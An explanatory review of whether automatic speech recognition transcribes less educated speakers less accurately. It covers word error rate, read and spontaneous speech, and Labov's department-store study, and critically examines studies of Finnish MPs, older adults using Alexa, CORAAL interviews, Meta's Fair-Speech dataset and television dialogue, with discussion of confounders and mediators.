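# Speech recognition accuracy by speaker education level, and the effect of training on read-aloud speech

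## What do word error rate, read speech and education level mean?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, called a recogniser here, converts recorded or live speech into written words. Recognisers caption videos, take dictation and run voice assistants. Hospitals, police forces and probation services increasingly use them to write up conversations in which one wrong word can matter. Recognisers' accuracy varies with the speaker's accent, age and ethnicity. It may also vary with education, so that someone who left school at sixteen gets a worse transcript than a graduate. If so, one possible cause is that many of the recordings used to train recognisers are of people reading aloud. Few researchers have measured education directly. Most have recorded social class, income or dialect, which overlap with education but are not the same.

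### How a recogniser learns

A recogniser learns from recordings paired with their transcripts. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes how older systems divided the work among separate components. An acoustic model mapped the audio onto speech sounds, a pronunciation model, in effect a dictionary, linked strings of sounds to words, and a language model estimated which word sequences were likely. For example, "brakes" and "breaks" sound identical, so the language model used the neighbouring words to choose between them, giving "brakes" the higher probability after "the car's". Engineers trained the components independently, and a mistake at one stage carried over into the next.

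Most current systems are end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network converts audio directly to text. During training, the network produces text for a recording, a formula measures how much that text differs from the human transcript, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The procedure repeats these steps many times across the whole collection of recordings.

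In one common design, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out for students, an encoder converts the audio into a sequence of numerical summaries and a decoder then writes the transcript piece by piece. The probability of each piece is

P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

where X is the audio and y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ are the pieces already written. Because each piece depends on what precedes it, the network absorbs a language model from its training transcripts, although nobody has installed one as a separate part. Other designs predict each slice of text independently of the rest. Engineers then usually add an outside language model and pick the transcript with the best combined score:

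score(y) = log P(y | X) + α log P(y)

The first term measures how well the words fit the audio, and the second measures how likely the word sequence is in the language. The weight α sets how much the second term counts. When several transcripts fit the audio about equally well, the second term largely determines which one is chosen, which tends to favour standard wording.

The amount of training data has grown enormously. OpenAI trained Whisper, a widely used recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, with transcripts of uneven quality. Another approach starts with audio that has no transcripts. The network first learns general patterns of speech by identifying masked stretches of the audio. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of a particular kind. Tabrej and colleagues report that one such system, wav2vec 2.0, needed as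 little as ten minutes of transcribed speech for fine-tuning to do very well on a standard audiobook test.

### Counting the errors

The usual measure of accuracy is word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript, the human transcript that serves as the correct answer, and finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. Then

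WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words in the reference. Take the sentence "he was fixing to go to the store", in which "fixing to" is Southern American English for "about to", and suppose that a recogniser outputs "he was fixed in to go to store".

| Reference | he | was | fixing | – | to | go | to | the | store |
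|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | he | was | fixed | in | to | go | to | – | store |
| Error | | | substitution | insertion | | | | deletion | |

The reference has 8 words and the output has 3 errors, so WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. WER can be much higher in real conversation. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a telephone call in which the recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion on a 13-word utterance, a WER of 76.9%.

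WER can exceed 100%, because inserted words add to the errors while N stays the same. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, examined five-minute samples of conversation from thirteen young men in Bradford and Leicester. The recogniser once transcribed "summer's" as "some of us". The ordinary count gives one substitution and two insertions against a single reference word, or 300% if the word stood alone. They counted it as one error, since the recogniser got one spoken word wrong. Their overall figure, errors in about 10% of the transcripts' content, is therefore not strictly a WER and would probably be higher if calculated as one.

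The formula also gives every word the same weight. Omitting either "the" or "not" from "I did not take the money" gives a WER of one in six, although omitting "not" reverses the meaning. According to Jurafsky and Martin, researchers broadly agree that a measure that gave important words more weight would be an improvement, but they have not found one that suits every use. In the Bradford and Leicester recordings, 88.5% of substitutions failed to keep the original meaning. About a quarter of all substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded much like the original, so a reader checking the transcript would have little reason to suspect an error. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

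Two recognisers with equal WERs can thus make errors that differ greatly in how much harm they do. WER also depends on how the reference transcript was written. If the transcriber typed "gonna" and the recogniser output "going to", a strict scoring rule can count errors even though both versions are accurate. Some speech cannot be scored at all. Harrington and colleagues could not make out 69 stretches of their recordings even after repeated listening. The recogniser produced words for 57 of them, but the researchers had to leave these out because they had no reliable reference to compare them with.

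### Read, prepared and spontaneous speech

Read speech is what people produce when they read a text aloud. Prepared speech is planned in advance but not fully read, like a lecture or a parliamentary speech. Spontaneous speech is unplanned, as in conversation or an interview answer. Researchers' labels vary a little. For example, *ESB* (2022), a benchmark of eight English datasets, sorts speech into narrated, oratory and spontaneous, roughly the same three categories.

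The best-known collection of read speech is LibriSpeech, which has over 1,000 hours of audiobooks recorded by volunteers. The books are out of copyright, so many contain old-fashioned language. Common Voice, a much larger collection in 133 languages, has volunteers read scripted sentences, often from Wikipedia. In both collections, the speakers read words that someone else wrote. Someone who says "I were" at home will usually read "I was" if that is what's written. Read speech can therefore preserve a person's accent but lose most of their grammar and vocabulary.

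People also sound different when they read. Jurafsky and Martin note that speakers seem to slow down and speak more clearly when they read without an audience or talk to a machine. In conversation, people break off, repeat themselves and shorten small words, sometimes reducing a pronoun to a single unstressed vowel. Spontaneous speech also varies in formality. Recorded interviews are unscripted, but people are careful about how they talk in front of a microphone and a stranger, so they speak more formally than they do with their family.

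Recognisers make fewer errors on read speech than on spontaneous speech. In the textbook's figures, from around 2023 and 2024, good systems had error rates of 1.4% on the easier part of LibriSpeech, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on calls mostly between friends or relatives, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Harrington and colleagues cite a public leaderboard from 2026 on which the top system had error rates of around 2% on read speech and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech. These comparisons overstate the effect of reading aloud, because the recordings also differ in noise, microphones and the number of people talking at once.

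The 1.4% also calls for caution because the speakers in LibriSpeech's "clean" part were those an earlier recogniser transcribed well. LibriSpeech's creators ran a recogniser trained on read newspaper text over all the audio, calculated each speaker's WER, and put roughly the half with the lowest WERs in "clean" and the rest in "other". The "clean" speakers also have accents closer to US English.

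### Accent, dialect and social position

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. Derwing and Munro (2008), in *Putting accent in its place*, use the word both for differences that come from region or class and for the influence of a first language on the pronunciation of a second. A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own regular pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. The standard variety is the one used in schools, broadcasting and most published writing. A colloquialism is a word or phrase that is common in informal talk and rare in formal writing. Speakers of any variety use colloquialisms, including highly educated speakers.

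One utterance can combine dialect grammar, colloquial wording and a regional accent. A speaker in the Bradford and Leicester recordings said "I were like, just messing about". The "were" is dialect grammar, "messing about" is colloquial, and the accent is in the vowels. The recogniser transcribed this as "I don't like just messing about". An error rate for "dialect speakers" combines the effects of all three features unless the researcher separates them.

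One of the founding results of sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, is that pronunciation varies regularly with social position. In November 1962 the American linguist William Labov visited three Manhattan department stores: the expensive Saks Fifth Avenue, the mid-priced Macy's and the cheap S. Klein. New Yorkers at the time varied in whether they pronounced the r in words like "fourth" and "floor". Labov asked staff for a department he knew was on the fourth floor. When they answered "fourth floor", he leaned forward and said "Excuse me?", and they usually repeated it with more emphasis, which gave him up to four chances to hear an r. Then he walked out of sight and wrote down what he had heard. He collected 264 of these exchanges in about six and a half hours, and none of the staff knew he was studying their speech.

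In *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores*, Labov (1972) reports that 62% of the staff at Saks pronounced the r at least some of the time, against 51% at Macy's and 20% at S. Klein. At S. Klein, pronunciation of the r also rose with emphasis, from 5% in the most casual position to 18% in the most emphatic. This suggests that at least some of the staff there shared the idea of which form was proper, even though they seldom used it.

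Race might have produced part of this pattern, though the stores rank in the same order when Black employees are excluded. Black employees made up 3% of the sample at Saks, 14% at Macy's and 25% at S. Klein, and nearly all of those at S. Klein left the r out. Race is therefore a possible confounder, a factor related to both of the things being compared that can make them seem directly linked. Without the Black employees, the shares in Labov's counts are roughly 62%, 52% and 25%.

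Guy's *Saks vs. Macys* repeated the study in the two remaining stores 54 years after the original. The proportion of staff who always pronounced the r had risen 2.8-fold in both, and it was still higher at Saks. Pronouncing the r is not inherently better, since standard pronunciation in the south of England leaves it out in the same words.

Labov measured the standing of the store where each person worked. He wrote that a scale of occupations would put the staff of all three stores on the same level, and that a scale of incomes would probably put Macy's slightly on top, since Saks seemed to pay less. Education might have ranked the staff in the same order as the stores' prestige, but he had no evidence on it. The study is often cited as showing that speech varies with socioeconomic status. It supports that claim, using the store as a proxy for status, but it did not measure anyone's schooling.

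Education level means the highest stage of schooling a person completed, or the number of years they spent in school. Income is what a person earns, and it can change long after schooling ends. Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's social position, measured by a mix of education, occupation and income that varies between studies. Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024), in *Classist Tools*, also count wealth. Social class uses such measures to sort people into groups, often upper, middle and lower. *Classist Tools* also describes the Great British Class Survey, which drew on more than 160,000 responses and used people's money, social contacts and cultural life to define seven classes, from an elite down to a "precariat". A plumber who left school at sixteen may earn more than a lecturer with a doctorate, and would then rank higher by income but lower by education.

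Combining education with other measures in one score can hide a result. In *Differential Effects of Educational and Occupational Cognitive Reserve on Foreign-Accented Speech Evaluation*, Sypiańska and Cal (2026) had thirty British adults aged 66 to 84 rate recordings of foreign-accented English. Listeners who scored higher on education rated the speech as easier to understand, while those who scored higher on the complexity of their past work rated it as harder. A composite score for education, work and leisure activities showed no reliable link to ease of understanding. The sample is small and the study concerns the education of listeners rather than speakers, but the result is still a reason not to read "low SES" as "little schooling".

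### Intelligibility and brittleness

When a recogniser does badly with a group of speakers, one possible explanation is that people also find them hard to follow. Testing this requires a measure of human understanding, but everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish between intelligibility, comprehensibility and strength of accent. Intelligibility is the share of a speaker's words that a given group of listeners correctly identifies. To measure it, researchers usually ask listeners to write down what they hear, then count the correct words. Comprehensibility is how easy or difficult listeners find the speech to follow. Strength of accent is how far the pronunciation seems to differ from a norm, commonly the listener's own.

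In *Foreign accent, comprehensibility and intelligibility, redux*, Munro and Derwing revisit their 1995 study of second-language learners and stress its finding that speech can be heavily accented and still highly intelligible. A listener's remark that someone "has a thick accent" is therefore poor evidence of how many words the listener understood. People's own estimates of how much they understood are also poor evidence. Sypiańska and Cal asked for such estimates and call them "perceived intelligibility" to distinguish them from a count of correct words.

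The definition specifies "a given group of listeners" because intelligibility depends on who is listening. Munro, Derwing and Holtby (2012), in *Evaluating individual variability in foreign accent comprehension*, argue that it does not lie wholly in the speaker or in the sound. They played forty short statements, each read by a different Cantonese speaker of English, and asked listeners to judge them true or false, a task that earlier work had found to give much the same results as transcription. Adult native speakers of English averaged 87%, with individual scores ranging from 75% to 95%. Yet listeners also agreed a good deal about which statements were difficult. Across the forty statements, the scores of Mandarin-speaking listeners correlated at 0.83 with those of listeners who spoke Russian or Ukrainian, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both speaker and listener therefore contribute,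 at least for second-language speech. These results from learners may not apply to people who grew up with a dialect.

A recogniser is brittle if it loses much of its accuracy on speech unlike its training data, even though listeners who know the variety understand it. Jurafsky and Martin state as a general rule that speech is easier to recognise when the speaker uses the variety on which developers trained the system. Checking whether listeners understand the speech requires a test with people. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 5% on the standard variety and 30% on a dialect. If listeners from the dialect's home region write down 97 of every 100 words correctly, the recogniser is brittle. If they also miss about 30, because the speakers mumble or the microphone was across the room, the high error rate is not a sign of brittleness. If listeners from elsewhere miss 30, the result is inconclusive,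 since they may be as unfamiliar with the dialect as the recogniser is.

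## Do speakers with less education get less accurate transcripts?

Few researchers have checked whether less educated speakers get less accurate transcripts, and it makes sense to check this before asking whether brittle recognisers are the cause. Cercas Curry and colleagues point out that language technology researchers study social position less often than age or gender. Those who do study it often use class. A class label may or may not take schooling into account, so readers have to look up how it was assigned.

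### Members of the Finnish Parliament

*Finnish Parliament ASR corpus* (Virkkunen, Rouhe and colleagues, 2022) presents over 3,000 hours of speech by 449 speakers in the Finnish Parliament, recorded between 2008 and 2020. The parliament provides details about its members, so the researchers could compare word error rate (WER) by gender, age and education. The speech mixes prepared statements with more spontaneous debate.

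Their official test sets contain only five hours of speech each, too little for comparing groups of people. They therefore trained an extra recogniser on about 100 hours of the speech and tested it on most of the rest, with no speaker in both parts. This recogniser was weak, with a WER of 22.6% on a separate set of development recordings, against 14.5% for a version trained on the whole collection. Its WER on the large new test set was 23.3%. To keep the parliamentary transcripts out of the test, they used a language model trained on newspapers, journals and books from the 1990s, which would tend to favour written Finnish.

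Men with at least a master's degree had a lower average WER than men with less education, but the researchers saw no such difference among women. Women also had lower WERs than men at each education level, although they supplied only 22% of the speech samples used for training. The researchers present the education result in a chart without giving the average WER for each level, so the size of the difference among men is unclear. They also report no significance test for it. They did test speakers' political party and dialect (guessed from birthplace) in a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effects of several factors at once. Neither had a significant effect.

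Members of parliament are an unusual group in which to look for an effect of education, because they speak in public for a living and are speaking in a formal chamber. A member with little schooling probably sounds more like other politicians than like other people with little schooling, so any gap would tend to be smaller than in the general population.

The reference transcripts could have the opposite effect. The parliament's transcribers edit speeches for readability, leaving out hesitations and repetitions and replacing spoken forms with written ones. For example, "me mennään", an everyday way of saying "we go", becomes "me menemme". If a recogniser correctly outputs "mennään", the scoring program counts an error. Men without a master's degree may use more of these everyday forms, which would give them a higher WER even if the recogniser transcribed every word exactly. The researchers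 corrected the newer of the small test sets by hand, but they took the huge test set from the uncorrected training material.

Their breakdown of the errors is consistent with this explanation. In 22.2% of the substitutions, the recogniser's word and the reference word were different forms of the same dictionary word, as "mennään" and "menemme" are. However, Finnish words take many endings, and recognisers often get them wrong anyway. Mix-ups between small grammatical words made up another 4.9% of substitutions, and the researchers suspected that many of these also came from the transcribers' edits.

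The Finnish result suggests that WER can vary with education even within a small political elite, but it gives little indication of the size of the variation among other speakers.

### Older adults reading commands to Alexa

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about dementia but also takes education into account. The researchers used recordings of 83 older adults in the United States: 30 with normal cognition, 28 with mild cognitive impairment and 25 with dementia. Each person read a fixed list of commands, such as "Alexa, turn the bedroom light on", to a real Amazon device over a video call. The researchers transcribed the recordings with the small and medium versions of Whisper.

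Education had no significant effect on word error rate (WER) in a regression that also included cognitive status, age, gender, race and experience with voice assistants. WER averaged about 32% for people with dementia, 14% for those with mild impairment and 12% for those with normal cognition.

The sample could hardly have revealed a difference in accuracy by education level, because only two of the 83 speakers had stopped at high school. Another 17 had some college education, 24 had a college degree and 40 had a further degree, so most of the comparison is between people with one degree and people with more than one.

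How many speakers would be enough? Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each of two groups:

n > 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in WER that the researcher wants to detect, and σ is the typical spread in WER among speakers in the same group. The two z values depend on the risks the researcher will accept of a false alarm and of missing a real difference. With a difference of 10 percentage points, a spread of 15 points and the usual levels of risk, the researcher needs about 35 speakers per group. Because δ is squared, detecting a difference of 5 points takes four times as many, about 140. Recording more speech from each person helps only up to a point, since people in the same group still differ from one another.

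With so few early school-leavers, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a large effect. Cohn and colleagues publish their regression coefficients, which allow a rough estimate if they used the standard coding for ordered categories in R, their statistics software. In the straight-line trend, WER is about 3 points higher for the most educated speakers than for the least educated, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. So the least educated speakers could have a WER up to 8 points higher than the most educated, which would be a big difference when healthy speakers average 12%.

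The task also hid any differences in grammar and word choice, because everyone read the same sentences and the researchers discarded recordings in which people went off task.

### Social class in interviews with African American speakers

Studies of class and income have found larger and more consistent differences. One of the most striking appears in *ASR4REAL* (Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve, 2021). The researchers, then at Facebook, tested ten recognisers on several kinds of speech, including interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), in which African American residents of several US communities talk about subjects such as school, work and their neighbourhood.

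The researchers calculated a WER for each speaker and then took the median for each class group, which keeps a few extreme speakers from distorting the result. The median was higher for the lower class group with all ten recognisers. The best model overall was the largest version of RASR, which its developers had trained to cope with varied recordings. Its median WER was 25.2% for the higher group and 43.9% for the lower group. Google's commercial service had medians of 29.1% and 49.7%. Four versions of wav2vec 2.0, all fine-tuned on audiobooks, had medians of 38% to 44% for the higher group and 77% to 108% for the lower group.

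These systems are now outdated, and several were close to useless on this kind of conversation. But the gaps are wide, and they appeared in systems with quite different designs. All the speakers are African American, so race cannot explain the gaps, though differences in how strongly the speakers use dialect might.

Riviere and colleagues conclude that transcript accuracy increases with the speaker's wealth, but CORAAL does not measure wealth. According to the *CORAAL User Guide* (Kendall and Farrington, 2018), the corpus assigns class in two quite different ways, depending on when the interviews took place.

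The older interviews, from Washington, DC, in 1968 and 1969, come from a study by the linguist Ralph Fasold. Fasold rated each speaker's occupation, type of house and residential area, and combined the ratings in a weighted score:

class score = 5 × occupation + 4 × house type + 3 × residential area

A higher score means a lower position. For example, one young man under 19 had ratings of 7, 6 and 5, which gives 35 + 24 + 15 = 74, or "lower working class". The formula does not include education, which the corpus lists separately in categories from elementary school to graduate school.

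For the newer Washington interviews, recorded from 2015 to 2017, fieldworkers estimated each person's class from what they knew of the person and the local African American community. Kendall and Farrington warn users not to treat these estimates as the result of a sociological analysis. The fieldworkers also noted people's education, which may have influenced their estimates, but the guide gives no rule for weighting it.

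The same code can also stand for different classes, such as code 2, which means upper working class in the 1960s interviews but lower middle class in the newer ones. Riviere and colleagues label their two groups "upper and lower working class" but do not explain which codes they used. Those labels match only the 1960s interviews, which include 21 upper-working-class and 20 lower-working-class speakers in the 2018 version of the corpus. Of these 41 people, 26 were under 19. If the 25.2% and 43.9% come from these speakers, the comparison provides very little evidence about education level, since most of them were probably still at school or had only just left.

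Alternatively, "upper" may refer to the highest code, which covers middle-class and upper-class speakers. The gap would then be less surprising, because the groups would differ much more in social position.

In either case, the comparison leaves out many people. According to the search page of the University of Oregon's *CORAAL* site, only three parts of the corpus have class codes. Google's median WER for all CORAAL speakers was 58.1%, higher than its median for either class group, which would be impossible if everyone belonged to one of the two groups. Many of the remaining speakers must have had higher WERs than the typical speaker in the lower group. Region, recording quality or something else therefore made a difference at least as large as the one between the class groups.

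CORAAL lists schooling for individual speakers, so a researcher could run a much more direct test by repeating the comparison with speakers grouped by education instead of class. The ICSI corpus of recorded meetings also includes speakers' education level.

### Income and voice commands

More recent evidence comes from Fair-Speech, a dataset that Meta built to compare recognisers across groups of speakers. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record voice-assistant commands on mobile devices. The speakers reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, first language and income. Later researchers call the income brackets "socioeconomic status", but the brackets include neither education nor occupation.

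The dataset has 335 speakers in the low-income bracket (up to $50,000 a year), 217 in the middle bracket ($50,000 to $100,000) and only 41 in the "affluent" bracket above that. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, 2026) ran nine recognisers on it. Five of them, the Qwen3, Canary and Granite models, use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to write the transcript. The WERs, in percent, were as follows.

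| Recogniser | Low income | Middle income | Affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 30.9 | 34.4 | 30.5 |
| Whisper small | 10.6 | 13.8 | 6.4 |
| Whisper medium | 8.8 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 4.2 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 6.3 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 9.1 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 8.0 | 8.6 | 5.1 |

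Affluent speakers had the lowest WER with every recogniser. The middle income bracket had the highest WER with every recogniser except Whisper large-v3, where the middle and low brackets were almost equal. WER therefore did not fall steadily as income rose.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the recogniser. With Whisper large-v3, the word error rate for low-income speakers was more than twice that for affluent speakers. The difference was 0.8 percentage points with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the most accurate of the nine recognisers on this dataset.

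Veliche and colleagues had found much the same pattern in 2024 with four recognisers, two of Meta's own and two versions of Whisper. Affluent speakers had the lowest WER with all four, and middle-income speakers had the highest with three. They tested one Meta model's results with a regression that allowed for differences between individual speakers. Middle-income speakers differed significantly from each of the other groups, but the difference between low-income and affluent speakers was not significant. The estimate of that difference was very uncertain because there were only 41 affluent speakers.

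That model also had a slightly lower raw WER for the middle income bracket (4.54%) than for the low bracket (4.95%), but in the regression the middle bracket was about 20% higher. A few low-income speakers with very high error rates probably raised their bracket's raw average. Small differences in raw WER between income brackets are therefore not very reliable.

Herron and colleagues reanalysed Fair-Speech by comparing speakers who were alike in the other recorded traits, such as ethnicity and gender, and found no broad effect of socioeconomic background. The accuracy gap between income groups may therefore be due to something else that differs between them.

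Word choice may also account for some of the differences between groups. Veliche and colleagues, who created the dataset, report that they gave people broad prompts, such as asking how they would search for a song, and that the speakers made up their own commands. Ginjala and colleagues state that everyone read the same sentences, which would rule out any effect of wording, but the dataset's creators are the more reliable source on how it was recorded.

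This makes Fair-Speech more useful than the Alexa recordings for studying education, since people's own vocabulary and grammar could affect the results. Its reference transcripts are also better for this than the Finnish ones, because the transcribers kept colloquial words and repetitions as spoken. Fair-Speech still covers only a narrow kind of speech, and its recordings average seven seconds.

### Class on television

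Cercas Curry and colleagues used fictional characters instead, because they found no existing dataset that was large enough and gave the speakers' socioeconomic background, and they did not want to collect such sensitive information about private individuals. They chose 19 television shows and films from the United States and the United Kingdom and gave each a class label based on its setting and main characters. For example, they labelled *The Wire* lower class, *Breaking Bad* middle class and *Arrested Development* upper class. They then transcribed the audio with three recognisers: wav2vec 2.0, its multilingual relative XLS-R, and the medium version of Whisper.

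In the American shows, WER was lower where the characters were of higher class and where they were white. The pattern was strongest for wav2vec 2.0. The paper gives these results in a chart, so the exact gaps are hard to state.

The method has serious limits, mostly due to the scoring. The researchers used subtitles as the reference transcripts, checking a random sample by hand and assuming the rest were accurate. But subtitles often shorten what people say so that viewers have time to read them. If a character says "I ain't never seen that guy before, I swear" and the subtitle reads "I've never seen that guy", a recogniser that outputs every spoken word correctly gets one substitution and four insertions against a five-word reference, a WER of 100%. If subtitlers cut or tidy up lower-class dialogue more than upper-class dialogue, this alone would create a class gap in WER.

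The researchers also could not separate the characters' speech, because neither source identified who was speaking and the subtitle timestamps often failed to match those from the recogniser. They therefore joined all the words of an episode into one string and calculated a single WER for it. As a result, the lawyers and police commanders in *The Wire* count towards the figure for a lower-class show, and the figure for *Downton Abbey* combines aristocrats and servants.

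The WER for a whole episode also depends on music, traffic, gunfire and people talking over one another, which differ from show to show. The lower-class Black shows include *The Wire* and *When They See Us*, both dramas about crime and policing. The only upper-class Black show the researchers name when describing their selection is *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, a studio sitcom. A difference in WER between these shows could come from class or from the difference in background sound between a street scene and a living-room set. Although the dataset has 95,000 utterances, the comparison depends on a handful of shows in each category.

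Finally, the speech is scripted and performed by actors. Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that highly rated shows are likely to have realistic performances, and they cite research that found important similarities between television dialogue and real conversation. That is a fair defence of using television to study language in general, but it is less convincing for class, because an actor playing a lower-class character may exaggerate the features that audiences associate with that class. The class labels are also only loosely related to education or income. For example, *The Sopranos* is labelled lower class, although its main character is a mob boss with a large suburban house.

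### How strong is the evidence?

The direct evidence on education is weak. The Finnish difference appeared only among male politicians, and its size is unknown. The Alexa study found no effect, but almost none of its participants had stopped at high school. Neither study involved everyday conversation, where differences in vocabulary and grammar could affect the transcript most.

Most of the evidence therefore uses proxies for education. In studies of recognisers dating from 2021 to 2026, the most privileged group tended to get the most accurate transcripts, but the studies measured privilege by occupation and housing, a fieldworker's impression, income or the setting of a television show. Applying these results to education assumes that people with less schooling are in much the same position as people with worse jobs, poorer housing or lower incomes. These things tend to go together, so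 the results are a reasonable rough guide to the direction of the effect, but they give no basis for estimating how many more errors someone who left school at sixteen should expect than a graduate.

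## Is education the cause, or does it stand in for something else?

If graduates had a clearly different WER from people who left school early, schooling might have caused the gap by changing how people speak. But people who stay in education might also differ from those who leave in age, home region or first language, and might have got better transcripts anyway because of those differences. An analysis that doesn't separate these explanations can show an effect of education that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

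### Confounders and steps on the path

Age is a confounder in most countries, because older people tend to have had less schooling and their voices and vocabulary differ from those of younger people. A fair comparison is therefore between people of about the same age. Schools teach vocabulary, however, so if graduates get better transcripts because they use more of the words found in written text, vocabulary is a mediator, meaning a step on the causal path from schooling to WER.

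| Factor | Link with schooling | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older generations spent fewer years in school | Confounder |
| Region of upbringing | Some regions have fewer schools and universities, and accents of their own | Confounder |
| Ethnicity | Access to schooling is unequal, and some groups have a distinct dialect | Confounder |
| First language | Children may leave earlier if lessons are in another language | Confounder |
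| Vocabulary | Schools teach words that are common in writing | Step on the path |
| Practice in formal speech | Students give presentations and attend interviews | Step on the path |
| Dialect | Families pass it on, and schools often discourage it | Both |
| Phone quality | Qualifications raise income, which buys a better microphone | Mostly a step |
| Background noise | Income and occupation affect where people live and talk | Mostly a step |

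The dialect people learn at home, before they start school, is a confounder. They may change it later, though, so the way they speak in a recording as adults is partly a result of schooling.

Practice in formal speech is hard to measure, but a small Scottish example suggests that speaking style matters a great deal. In *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, Markl and Lai ran Google's recogniser on 13 audio diaries that people in and around Edinburgh recorded during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among the six Scottish speakers, WER ranged from 20.9% to 88.9%. People who seemed to be reading from notes were more fluent and had lower error rates, while the speaker with the highest rate made many false starts and used several Scots words. The results don't include each speaker's schooling, so they can't show whether education explains these differences.

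Controlling for a factor means comparing people who are alike in it. This removes a misleading link if the factor is a confounder, but it removes part of education's effect if education affects WER through that factor. The study of older adults reading commands to Alexa may have had this second problem, because its regression controlled for cognitive status. If schooling helps protect people against dementia, that control hid some of education's effect on WER.

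Researchers should control for noise and phone quality if they want to know whether recognisers cope worse with less educated people's speech, but not if they want to know whether these people get worse transcripts in daily life, since a cheap phone in a crowded flat is one of the reasons. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) describes a way to control for noise in Fair-Speech. The team estimated the noise in each recording, removed the part of WER that noise predicted, and looked for ethnic differences in what was left. The differences remained in all 34 versions of the models they tested, and the measured disparity grew by 15% on average. Ordinary background noise therefore doesn't explain the ethnic gap in this dataset, although the estimate misses echo and some kinds of distortion. The same check on Fair-Speech's income brackets would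 be more relevant to education.

Researchers can also draw the assumed causes as a diagram and estimate the strength of each arrow. Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, did this for age, gender, pronunciation ability, vocabulary difficulty, noise and the number of words in a recording. Children's voices and pronunciation both develop with age, so a simple correlation between pronunciation and WER would partly reflect age. Age and the number of words had the largest effects, ahead of noise and pronunciation. These estimates depend on the diagram being correct, and the researchers drew it from existing knowledge. To draw a similar diagram for education, researchers would have to decide, for example, whether dialect comes before or after schooling.

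### One gap with two possible histories

Invented numbers show why the order matters. Suppose that a recogniser has a WER of 10% on the standard variety and 30% on a dialect, whatever the speaker's schooling. Suppose also that 20% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates speak the dialect, and that everyone says the same number of words. Then

graduates: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

non-graduates: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

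Transcription accuracy differs by 8 percentage points between graduates and non-graduates overall, but it is the same for graduates and non-graduates who speak the same dialect. A regression that includes dialect will therefore estimate the effect of education as zero.

The regression's estimate of zero may be wrong. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people are graduates, and that 60% of both graduates and non-graduates spoke the dialect at eighteen. University then leads 200 of the 300 graduates who spoke it to use the standard variety, at least when they are being recorded. In this case education causes the whole 8-point gap, but the regression still estimates its effect as zero.

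Suppose instead that nobody changes how they speak. Of the 600 people who grew up with the standard variety, 400 go to university, compared with 100 of the 400 who grew up with the dialect. In this case, education causes none of the gap, and the regression gives the right answer.

The recordings and error rates could be identical whether university changes how people speak or the people who attend already spoke differently. To tell which is true, a researcher needs to know how people spoke before university, or at least how their families spoke. Sending more people to university would lower the average WER only if university changes how they speak. The distinction matters less for developers, because a recogniser that handled the dialect as well as the standard variety would close the gap in either case.

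### Unbalanced groups in Fair-Speech

Real datasets contain several of these overlaps at once. In the raw figures for Fair-Speech, error rates are much higher for men than for women, higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group, and higher for native speakers of English than for people with another first language. With Whisper large-v2, for instance, Veliche and colleagues measured a WER of 7.9% for men and 3.9% for women, and 6.1% for native speakers and 3.8% for the rest. Herron and colleagues took these results as warning signs. Voices change little in middle age, and most studies find that recognisers are less accurate for non-native speakers.

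The ethnic mix of each group is a likely explanation for the gap between men and women. With the same recogniser, Black speakers had a WER of 9.5%, against 4.0% for white speakers. They were also the largest ethnic group, with 180 of the 593 speakers, and Black men supplied many more recordings than Black women. The average for men therefore includes a larger share of recordings from the group that the recogniser transcribed worst.

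Herron and colleagues removed such overlaps by comparing groups that differed in only one trait. They used three recognisers and left out very noisy recordings and speakers with extreme error rates. The income, age and gender gaps faded, but the gap between Black and white speakers persisted across the other traits. The comparison also explained the odd result for native speakers, because the only native speakers with clearly worse transcripts were Black.

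The finding on income is weaker than the one on ethnicity. Fair-Speech has four age brackets, two genders, seven ethnic groups and three income brackets. Even with first language reduced to "English" or "other", these make 336 combinations, with fewer than two speakers each on average. Herron and colleagues' own formula requires about 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point difference. A moderate income gap could easily go undetected in groups this small, while the ethnic gap was large and consistent enough to detect.

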